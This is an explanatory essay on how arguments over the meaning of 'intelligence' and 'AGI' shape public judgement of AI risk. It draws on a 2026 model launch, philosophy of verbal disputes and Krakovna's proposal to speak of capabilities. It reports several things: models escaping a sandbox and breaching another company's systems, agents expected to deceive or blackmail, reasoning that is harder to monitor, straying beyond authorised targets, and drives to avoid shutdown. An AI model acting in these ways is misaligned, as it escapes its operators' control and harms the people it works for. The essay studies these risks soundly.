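# How disputes over the meaning of "intelligence" affect public reasoning about AI risk

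## The dispute over whether machines are intelligent, and what it has to do with risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, but people who use the term disagree about what to measure and where to draw the line. This is part of an older dispute over whether machines can be intelligent, or understand anything, at all. Both disagreements tend to come up when people discuss the dangers of AI. Someone warns that AI could do great harm, someone else replies that the machines are not really intelligent, and the conversation turns to what "intelligent" means. That might help the public judge the danger or distract them from it. A large and very public example occurred in September 2026.

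On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day decide AGI had arrived with Astra. His closing words to them were "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplied the chips used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The post had passed 10 million views by the next morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

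In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a scholarly body for the field, found no particular definition, test or evidentiary threshold in either man's statement. The Next Web took Brockman to be relying on OpenAI's phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify how to check whether a system qualifies. Brockman conceded much of this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. Huang had used a measure in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. It was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman had supplied it. Huang later called the AGI milestone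 senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot. His September statement left out the $1 billion measure, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

Specialists disputed the announcements for different reasons. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said in the same article that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim against. OpenAI's leaders were also divided, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

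On the Sunday of Huang's post, OpenAI also published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He called for extreme caution and wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He did not say whether Astra was AGI. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Axios quoted him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In one week, the public heard that a milestone had been reached, that it had not, that it meant nothing, and that the people building these systems were frightened of what came next.

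### How the meaning of "AGI" slipped

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still decline to call a model as strong as GPT-6 AGI, describes how researchers adopted the term to revive an old ambition. By about 2000, "artificial intelligence" had become a label for chess programs and spam filters. In 2001, a group who still hoped for machines with the whole range of human intelligence were planning a book and could not agree on a title. They rejected "real AI", and nobody liked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list, and the group adopted it in 2002. Around 2005, they discovered that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in a little-noticed article about automated arms production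 and the risks of technology.

The important word for these pioneers was "general", which set their project apart from programs that do one thing. One of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). He and his colleagues expected machines to pass that point and reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. AGI was the earlier stage, and Musser complains that people have since confused it with superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really wondering whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

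Yet breadth and level are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, could barely hold a conversation, but people could ask them almost any sort of question. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, judging by breadth. Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, thinks it is still missing, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Whether AGI arrived several years ago or has yet to arrive therefore depends on which of the older meanings one picks, and rival definitions lead to different conclusions about Astra in the same way.

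OpenAI has added two meanings. Its charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which concerns labour markets, while its phrase "generally smarter than humans" concerns minds. A system could plausibly meet one description without meeting the other. For some years a good deal of money depended on the word, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included terms that AGI would trigger. According to Musser, researchers used to redefine intelligence to exclude machines when programs beat people at chess and Go, but the leading labs now have reasons to remove the distinction between human and machine intelligence.

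### What AI risk covers

"AI risk" is a loose term too, though its parts are easier to list. It covers misuse, where people use AI for harmful ends such as breaking into computer systems or designing a pathogen, and accidents, where a system does damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Loss of human control is a more serious form of the same problem. Pachocki expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people to cooperate through bargaining, deception or blackmail. He also expects the boundary between misuse and loss of control to blur, because an agent trained for malicious work may go beyond what its operator intended.

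The remaining harms can occur without a malfunction. If AI can perform most tasks, many people could lose their work or bargaining power. If a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts, power could become extremely concentrated.

Risk assessment means judging what harm could happen, how likely and how bad it is, and what to do about it. For example, OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. In this report, a threshold is a stated level of capability, computation or effect at which a rule, contract or safeguard begins to apply. The possible harm was that, without its safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run an attacker's code inside well-defended web browsers.

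The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate. On a test that OpenAI built from software flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for the model before it. That is a steep rise, but the score doesn't measure the chance of an attack, which depends on who gets access and how well the targets are defended. Another result was more reassuring: in a trial of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would stray beyond its authorised target, the older model did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, which makes that result somewhat less reassuring.

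The harm from an attack would depend on what the compromised computers run, and Pachocki thinks agents will be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. OpenAI delayed the release for more testing, limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and added monitors that automatically stop suspicious activity. The company explained all this in its launch post without claiming that Astra was AGI.

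### How a fight over the word could mislead

There are at least four ways in which arguing about "AGI" or "intelligence" could leave the public worse at judging these dangers.

People may judge how dangerous an AI system is by whether it is called intelligent, rather than by what it can do. Suppose Walsh is right and an eight-year-old can still beat Astra at something trivial. A listener could easily conclude that the warnings are overblown, although the child's success has no bearing on what Astra can do to a web browser. The same mistake can cause alarm. Someone who associates AGI with the murderous computers of science fiction may be frightened by Huang's post, which contained no news about what the model could do to anyone. Pachocki says AI does not have to match every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous, only surpass enough of them.

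An argument may also change the sense of a word midway, so that its conclusion does not follow. Philosophers call this equivocation. Someone might argue that AGI has existed since 2023, that no catastrophe has followed, and that AGI is therefore safe. At the start, "AGI" means a system with a wide range of abilities, as it does for Agüera y Arcas. By the end, it means whatever the warnings are about, which is often a system far better than people at planning, hacking or research. Three years without a catastrophe from broad but clumsy systems are weak evidence that these much more capable ones are safe. Someone alarmed about AI could make the same mistake by arguing that AGI could outwit all of us, that Huang says AGI has arrived, and that we have therefore already lost control. Both arguments are invented, but people were using each of these senses of "AGI" that September.

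The dispute can also cause delay, because a school, a regulator or a company may put off a decision until somebody settles what counts as AGI. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, anticipated this the day after the launch. His *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) argues that a system can undermine the assumptions on which schools rest without satisfying every philosopher's definition. The delay would be worse if a safeguard took effect only "when AGI arrives", since its opponents could hold it off by keeping the definition in dispute. The Huxiu essay argues that disagreement is itself proof that AGI has not come, because a real crossing of the line would end the dispute. By that reasoning, the safeguard could not take effect until every sceptic was convinced.

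The remaining worry is who chooses the definition. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia processors would come online next. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and described the post as an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang clearly has an incentive, but as The Next Web pointed out, that does not make the claim false.

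Critics can also choose definitions that suit them. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to ten tasks from a bet he had made, several of them closer to superintelligence. If a seller or a sceptic picks a definition that makes a product sound more or less impressive, a member of the public who simply adopts it also adopts that person's view of how much to worry.

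### How it could help

Arguing over a word can still be useful, because it can bring out a premise that someone had not stated or perhaps even noticed. Johnson did this with the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. She said in Information Age that it contains a value judgement, since what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. Her point was about fairness to other kinds of value, but it also matters for risk. Anyone who expects serious risk to begin when machines outperform people at most paid work is assuming that danger rises with the share of paid work that machines do better than people. But very few people earn a living by finding unknown flaws in web browsers, so a model could become superb at it and barely change that share.

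Pachocki's warning also has a premise of this kind. He fears "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence", yet he also writes that this intelligence is not directly comparable to ours, and that training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than others. Asking what he means by "intelligence" is therefore partly asking whether progress in mathematics and coding will carry over to abilities that are harder to score, such as coping with an unfamiliar situation or deceiving an overseer, and a good part of the danger depends on the answer.

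Sometimes the two sides expect the machines to perform differently. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Their disagreement with those claims is partly about the meaning of a word, but it also suggests a prediction that the systems will do markedly worse on tasks unlike the ones they do well.

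ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI with puzzle-like games, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Based on this view, it had made a more precise prediction, that machines would continue to need more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize then reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves. The foundation gave up its prediction but still declined to call the model AGI, because its games, unlike the world, have fixed rules.

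## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

A critic might accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts for AGI, and a defender might reply that the foundation had always meant more by the term than skill at its own games. To judge that exchange, readers need to know how much of it is about what Astra can do and how much is about what to call it. Philosophers have a simple method for separating the two that anyone can use.

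### Taking the word away

William James told the best-known story about such disputes in 1907, and the philosopher David Chalmers retells it in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A man walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if they mean passing to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if they mean being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Once they make that distinction, James said, there is "no occasion for any farther dispute".

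Everyone in the story knows where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so watching them for longer would not settle the dispute. If two people disagreed about whether the animal on the trunk was a squirrel or a mouse, looking more closely could help. For Chalmers, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. Many real arguments are only partly verbal, since people can disagree about a word and about the facts at the same time. The same sentence can also start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. Whether a dispute over "Is Astra AGI?" is verbal therefore depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about.

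One side of a verbal dispute can be right. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true. One person says she lied, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, and another says she did not. The first will probably back down once he thinks about what lying is. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, because the two agreed about what Sue said and believed. Similarly, an official definition of AGI could show that someone was using the term wrongly without adding any new facts about a machine. People can also agree only verbally. Two people may both say that AGI has arrived when one means a chatbot with a wide range of abilities and the other means a machine that could outwit a government.

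People are often bad at defining their own words, so Chalmers recommends a procedure that does not require them to. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, which the parties still disagree about and which was part of their original dispute.
3. Judge the dispute by what turns up. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement over it is not itself about words, the original dispute was not wholly verbal and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

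One of his examples is the argument over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer. People who stop using the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether Simpson attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so they disagree about more than the word.

The second step needs care, because almost any two people can find something to disagree about. Chalmers suggests a rough check on whether the new sentence belongs to the original dispute. If the parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they should also agree that the original was true, and likewise if they agreed that it was false. He excludes cases where the new sentence settles the original only by settling how to use the word. For example, people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might settle it by finding out what the astronomers' society has ruled. If the parties also dispute the meaning of the replacement words, they bar those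 words and try again.

The method can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who stopped using it could not state their moral disagreements but would still have them. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks that in a language like English it is rare and affects only especially basic concepts.

For questions of the form "What is X?" Chalmers offers a shortcut called the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may then disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible for what they do, which is a real question. Or they may agree about everything that each kind of freedom involves and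 differ only over which deserves the name. Chalmers thinks that even if there is a further fact about which one is really freedom, as some philosophers would insist, it would be "fetishistic" to place much value on it once everything else is known. He would rather ask what role people want freedom to play, and then see what can play it.

### When the word itself matters

Chalmers thinks that words sometimes matter. A court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and the answer can change people's lives. Contracts raise the same problem, and he cites the Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also have strong connotations, so applying them to an act can affect what people think of it, even after a philosopher has carefully distinguished their senses.

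OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had terms that AGI would trigger, was a case of this kind. Two examples from Chalmers help to show what such a contract can make depend on a word. If a prize paid out only if the man goes round the squirrel, the judges could award it by settling how to use "goes round". But if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the position of a single particle, no decision about usage would settle where the particle was. A contract that mentions AGI resembles the prize, because a judge can decide what the parties owe each other by settling what "AGI" means, but the ruling doesn't change what the machine can do.

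In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people who mean different things by a word can still genuinely disagree, because each may be arguing for a particular use of it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't, although both have tasted it and know exactly how hot it is. Each may be right by their own standard, but cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice, so the standard they choose affects what the guests will eat.

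Their other cases have higher stakes. On a sports radio programme, people argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They knew his record but disagreed about whether a horse can be an athlete. In a policy debate, one speaker may call waterboarding torture under the United Nations definition, which covers inflicting severe suffering to get information or to punish. Another may deny it under a definition once used in the US Justice Department, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. James's remedy of distinguishing the two senses would not end this argument, because the speakers would still have to decide which one should govern the treatment of prisoners.

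Plunkett and Sundell's view is closer to Chalmers's than it may seem, and they acknowledge in a note that he makes a similar point about torture. They differ largely in emphasis. Chalmers wants people to get past disputes over words unless the word itself is the concern, while Plunkett and Sundell think that negotiation over words is widespread and often worthwhile. They also distinguish what people are disputing from why they dispute it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together, and people may argue about the word "athlete" because they disagree over whether horses deserve a certain kind of praise. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), Plunkett and Sundell add that a single exchange often expresses several disagreements at once, such as one about how people use a term and another about how they ought to use it.

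Rachel Rudolph points out in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023) that when people are merely talking past each other, the conflict disappears once they learn what the other means, but it persists when they are negotiating how to use a word. Alexander Kocurek gives an example of each in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*. Two people who disagree about whether a friend went to the bank will stop once they realise that one means a river bank. The other example is New York's sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, which the state's tax bulletin says include burritos. Legislators who argued over that classification could understand each other perfectly and still want "sandwich" to cover different foods. Kocurek thinks such people have incompatible plans for using the word, and that neither has to be mistaken about its current meaning.

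The parties may disagree about what sort of dispute they are having. Rudolph's main example is the *New York Times Magazine*'s 1619 Project, which described the protection of slavery as one of the colonists' "primary reasons" for declaring independence. A group of historians demanded a correction and called the matter one of "verifiable fact", while the magazine's editor and others defended the claim as a legitimate interpretation. Rudolph thinks that in most such cases the dispute really is over interpretation, even though one side doesn't recognise it. The same probably happens often with AI. People who declare that a machine is obviously intelligent, or obviously isn't, tend to believe that they are just describing the machine, so their account of what the argument is about is unreliable.

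### Choosing a better meaning

People who argue about how to use a word need a standard for judging the proposals. Setting one is part of conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving concepts instead of only describing how people use them. The label is fairly new. Herman Cappelen recalls in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* that it was not a central topic in philosophy a few years earlier, and that he had never seen interest in a topic grow so explosively.

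Rudolf Carnap had been doing something similar since the first half of the twentieth century. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains, the work starts with examples and informal remarks that make clear which use of the old concept is at issue. Carnap then asked four things of the replacement:

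- It should be more exact than the old concept.
- It should be similar enough to serve the old concept's intended uses, although it may classify some cases differently, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.
- It should be fruitful, which means useful in stating laws and in connecting with theories that already work.
- It should be as simple as the other three allow.

All four are matters of degree. Carnap described progress as moving from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to a numerical temperature.

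Carnap's own work on evidence shows what a good explication can do. He separated two things scientists might mean when they say that a finding confirms a hypothesis. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the probability of the hypothesis given that evidence is above a chosen threshold. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Mixing up these senses had led philosophers to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Suppose a test raises the probability that an AI system will deceive its operators from 1% to 5%. The test confirms that fear incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 50%. Two commentators could therefore disagree about whether the test supported the fear and both be right, because they were using "supported" in different senses.

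On this view no explication is uniquely correct, and different ones can serve different purposes. An economist and a security engineer could therefore adopt different explications of "intelligence" without either being wrong. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears under a more exact vocabulary was never genuine. That reply is less reassuring when the problem is a danger, because a more exact word may leave out something that people fear but can describe only vaguely.

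Sally Haslanger makes the question of purpose more explicit in *Gender and Race* (2000), which distinguishes three ways to take a question such as "What is knowledge?". We may be asking what our concept of knowledge is, what kind of thing, if any, we have been picking out with the word, or what the point of having the concept is and which concept would serve that point best. Haslanger takes the last approach to gender and race, writing that "the responsibility is ours to define them for our purposes." She wants concepts that help in fighting injustice, so she defines gender by people's position in a social hierarchy instead of by their anatomy. She does not present this as the only acceptable definition.

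Under Haslanger's approach, people would say what they need a concept of intelligence for before arguing about whether a machine is intelligent. Someone who wants to anticipate break-ins needs a concept that tracks the skills used to break in, while a school deciding what to teach needs a different one. Haslanger also sets conditions for giving a familiar word a new meaning. The word should keep its central functions, such as helping to explain the main things people already use it to explain, and the change should have acceptable goals and side effects. A company that redefined "AGI" to help its sales would have trouble meeting the second condition, even if its definition were clear.

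### Why the argument may never end

W.B. Gallie thought that some arguments over words cannot end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a championship with no points, no referee and no final. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction or spin. The champion is the team that plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. They disagree about which team deserves the title and about what should count as deserving it.

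He lists five features of such a concept. It expresses approval of an achievement, and that achievement has several parts. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders. Nobody can predict how changing circumstances will alter what counts as the achievement. And each side knows that others contest its use of the word, so it uses the word both to attack and to defend. Democracy is one of his examples. Some people think it is mainly the power to vote governments out, others an equal chance for all citizens to reach office, and others active participation in political life.

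Gallie realised that an ordinary confusion could have all these features, because the teams might simply be playing different games. He therefore added two conditions to justify continuing the contest. All sides must accept the authority of some original model, and it must be plausible that their rivalry preserves or develops what was good in that model. He admitted that none of his examples fits perfectly and that a contest can do too much harm, for instance by dividing the supporters into hostile political camps.

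"Intelligence" fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept fairly well. The word is usually a compliment, it covers many abilities, and people disagree about which matter most. Almost everyone treats the human mind as the model. It is harder to say whether the rivalry between definitions does any good, although ARC Prize's games suggest that it can produce a better test. If intelligence is a concept of this kind, a regulator who waits for an agreed definition may never get one. Gallie contrasts these concepts with scientific hypotheses, which compete under accepted methods and are usually decisively defeated in the end. That is a good reason to state as much of an argument about AI as possible in the form of hypotheses.

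Cappelen raises a different doubt, about whether anyone can carry out a plan to improve a word. A review of his book *Fixing Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that conceptual engineering is a process "we have little or no control over" and that particular changes are usually "incomprehensible and inscrutable". He thinks a word's meaning depends on a complicated mix of causes and norms, many of them outside any speaker's head. Critics have replied that individuals can still decide what they themselves will mean. Kocurek sensibly holds that a speaker can choose a meaning for their own use but cannot choose what the word means in English. By the same reasoning, a regulator can define "general intelligence" for one document, but people who read about the document in the news will probably assume the old meaning.

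Cappelen also generalized an objection of Strawson's. In Cappelen's version, quoted by McPherson and Plunkett (2024), revised concepts don't give us a better way to talk about our original subject, and "simply change the topic". He himself believes that a topic can survive a change in meaning. Sarah Sawyer, in *The Role of Concepts in Fixing Language* (2020), argues that he cannot explain how, because his theory doesn't use concepts. A new definition can lead to equivocation. For example, if a laboratory defined intelligence as a high score on its own test, it might show that high-scoring models were harmless without addressing people's fear of AI that pursues its own goals.

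### One argument, sorted

In an invented example of the method, Helen runs a hospital's computer network and Omar runs its budget. They are thinking of letting Astra look after the network overnight, and must decide whether to pay for a separate system to monitor Astra. Helen says they need the monitor because Astra is generally intelligent. Omar says Astra is not generally intelligent, just a very good tool, and that nobody needs to guard a tool. They agree to stop using the words "intelligent", "AGI", "smart", "thinks" and "understands".

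They start with what Astra can do now. Omar says it still fails at things an eight-year-old can manage, and Helen agrees. Helen says it worked out most of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, and Omar has read that too. Each had been citing one of these facts against the other person, but neither fact was in dispute. They do disagree about whether Astra could repair the network after a fault that no manual describes. Helen thinks it could, and Omar doubts it. Since "repair" is vague, they define it as getting the network running within an hour without losing any patient records, and they plan a trial on a copy of the network.

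Before the trial, Helen asks Omar whether a success would persuade him that Astra is generally intelligent. He says no, because it would only show that Astra is good with networks. So by Chalmers's check, the trial is not part of their dispute over the word. But the trial matters more to the hospital than the word does, because a system that can rebuild a network that well could probably also lock the staff out of it. An ability bears on risk when it could cause or prevent the harm in question, whether or not it would settle the argument about intelligence.

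They turn to how Astra will behave. Helen puts the chance that it will exceed its permissions and cause a serious outage within a year at 10%. Omar says 1%, and points to OpenAI's trial, in which Astra never strayed beyond its authorised target. Helen replies that a trial differs from a year of use in a hospital, and that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. This disagreement clearly bears on risk. Suppose an outage would cost £10 million, and the monitor costs £100,000 a year and would prevent half of such outages. The expected saving is the probability of an outage × £10 million × ½, which is £500,000 on Helen's estimate and £50,000 on Omar's, so she would buy the monitor and he would not. The saving equals the monitor's cost at a probability of 2%. If Omar's estimate were 4%, he would buy the monitor too, while still thinking that Helen exaggerates. For this decision,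 they only need to find out whether the chance is above or below 2%.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about values and policy. Suppose Helen accepts Omar's figure of 1%. She might still want the monitor, because the £10 million covers repairs and fines but not the patients who could die during an outage, and because those patients never agreed to the gamble. No test of Astra will settle how much these concerns should count, but weighing them is still part of risk assessment. Omar's dislike of giving a machine a compliment he reserves for people also reflects a value. It resembles the quarrel over Secretariat and doesn't affect whether the hospital needs a monitor.

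To see whether they still disagree about anything else, they try the subscript gambit. They use intelligent₁ for doing most office tasks about as well as a competent adult, and intelligent₂ for learning any human skill as efficiently as a human. They agree that Astra is intelligent₁ and that nobody has shown it to be intelligent₂. Omar then says that only something intelligent₂ could cause a lasting outage, because anything else would adapt too slowly once the staff began to fight back. That is a forecast about how an outage would unfold, and it can be wrong. If he dropped it but still insisted that only intelligence₂ should be called "intelligence", he and Helen would be arguing about a word again, as in the squirrel example.

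Omar might instead say that there is "nobody in there", meaning that Astra has no conscious experience. As Chalmers warned, he and Helen might then be unable to restate their disagreement in other words, but it could still be real. Helen can still ask what Astra would do differently on the network if it were conscious. Unless Omar has an answer, whether Astra is conscious does not affect the chance of an outage.

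The label could still matter to the hospital. Its insurance policy might exclude damage caused by "artificial general intelligence". Helen and Omar would then need a lawyer's opinion on how a court would read the clause, and the answer could decide who pays for an outage and whether the hospital is willing to go ahead without a monitor. Helen and Omar also plan to put up a notice for the night staff. Helen wants it to call Astra intelligent so that people will be wary of it, but Omar fears the word will make them trust it too much. They are negotiating over a word, but they also disagree about how the staff will react, which they could test by trying both versions of the notice.

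## The view that risk should be discussed without the word "intelligence"

Helen and Omar avoided the word "intelligent" for one conversation to find out what they disagreed about. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people should avoid it whenever they discuss catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 she recommended saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead. People would then describe a superintelligence as a system with "superhuman capabilities" or "super-competence".

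### What people hear in the word

Krakovna's main objection is that many people associate "intelligence" with things that have no bearing on the danger, such as being human, alive or conscious, or having emotions. Someone who is sure that a computer feels nothing may conclude that it cannot be a threat. People also connect the word with harmful beliefs and ideologies. Krakovna doesn't say which, but the use of intelligence tests to rank races is an obvious candidate. A listener with that history in mind may distrust a warning about superior machine intelligence before hearing what the warning is.

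The word "intelligence" also makes it easy to dismiss what AI systems achieve. When a system does something impressive, critics often reply that it lacks "true intelligence" or "real understanding". They may be right about its mind, but the system can still do what it just did. If critics raise the standard after each achievement, warnings about risk can always seem premature.

Krakovna thinks "intelligence" also draws attention to the wrong abilities. It makes people think of mathematics more readily than politics, yet a system that overpowered humans would probably need skill at manipulation and deception. The word is also so abstract that it can come to mean a mythical ideal no machine could reach. When a claim is about competence, people can ask "competence at what?" and get an answer. She bases these views on her own experience of such conversations and reports no experiment.

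The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of these worries widely known, likewise says that "true intentionality" is irrelevant to his concerns. Intentionality is what philosophers call the way thoughts are about things, and some philosophers deny that a computer's symbols are about anything. Bostrom defines superintelligence only in terms of cognitive performance. He keeps the word "intelligence" and tells readers which associations to ignore, whereas Krakovna doubts that the public will ignore them.

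*Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, follows her advice. In its view, a system that deceives people poses the same risk whether it does so through "real understanding" or sophisticated pattern matching. But it also argues that people can't measure what they haven't defined, which is a reason to define intelligence more carefully rather than avoid the word.

### The argument for catastrophe, restated

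Krakovna's version of the basic argument for catastrophic risk is that developers will probably build generally capable AI within "the next few decades", and that such AI is likely to outcompete or overpower humans.

She defines "generally capable" in terms that people who work on these risks already use. One definition describes AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Another, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The second is slightly awkward for her because Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition of intelligence. Her use of it suggests that she has little objection to the concept some researchers use, and is mainly worried about what other people take the word to mean.

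She supports the first step by pointing to the growing range of things that OpenAI's models could do between GPT-2 and GPT-4. She also cites scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, training data and training computation. She says the question of whether this trend amounts to growing intelligence is interesting but can distract people from what the growing capabilities imply. The trend has continued in the three years since, and the timeframe of "the next few decades" now looks cautious.

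For the second step, she points out that humans have driven other species to extinction, even though some animals may be more "intelligent" than humans in various ways. She attributes this to humans' general capabilities, such as language and technology, which let them control their environment. An AI with general capabilities greater than ours could do the same to us.

This step is weaker than the first, and changing the vocabulary does not strengthen it. Humans harmed other species partly to take their land or eat them, so the comparison depends on what AI systems will try to do as well as on what they can do. The textbook chapter distinguishes three things to measure: a system's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do by default) and how often it can get round its safeguards. OpenAI's finding that Astra never strayed beyond its authorised target was about propensity. Still,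 Krakovna's wording makes the gap easier to notice, because people who hear that a system could overpower us will naturally ask whether it would.

Krakovna advises avoiding the word only in discussions of catastrophic risk, because she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe without real understanding. People who build AI may be trying to reproduce some aspect of intelligence, or to give a machine a real understanding of the world, and she thinks it is useful to investigate how far they have succeeded. Not everyone agrees that the question of risk can be separated so neatly from the question of understanding, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell have disagreed over a version of this point.

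### Why not leave the dangerous capabilities out?

One reader of Krakovna's proposal pointed out that if people hear that the danger is AI becoming highly capable of deception, they may ask why anyone would build AI with that capability. The word "capabilities" can make an AI system sound like a car with optional extras, and a sensible manufacturer would leave out the dangerous ones. The reader did not think developers could simply leave deception out, because some ways of making AI more capable are so open-ended that they may produce it by accident. This could happen through what researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being shut down. But the reader thought that explaining this would mean talking about intelligence again.

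Krakovna agreed that listeners might think of capabilities as separate and optional, but said it is relatively easy to explain how deception arises as a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world. She added that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already provided examples. Another participant compared this to chess, where it is not surprising if a program that learns to play well also learns to feint. Krakovna also doubted that "intelligence" would be more persuasive. People who think engineers can avoid building deceptive systems, such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, often reject instrumental convergence as well, so they would object to the argument whichever word was used.

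One reader replied instead that people should use several phrases, including "cognitive ability", "general problem-solving ability" and "intelligence" itself. A listener who accepts a claim in one wording but resists it in another has noticed a confusion and can look into it. This reader also thought that "capability" was too broad, because it covers things like the strength of a robot's arm, while the central problem concerns minds. A phrase like "cognitive ability" makes it clearer why abilities such as planning, research and persuasion often arrive together.

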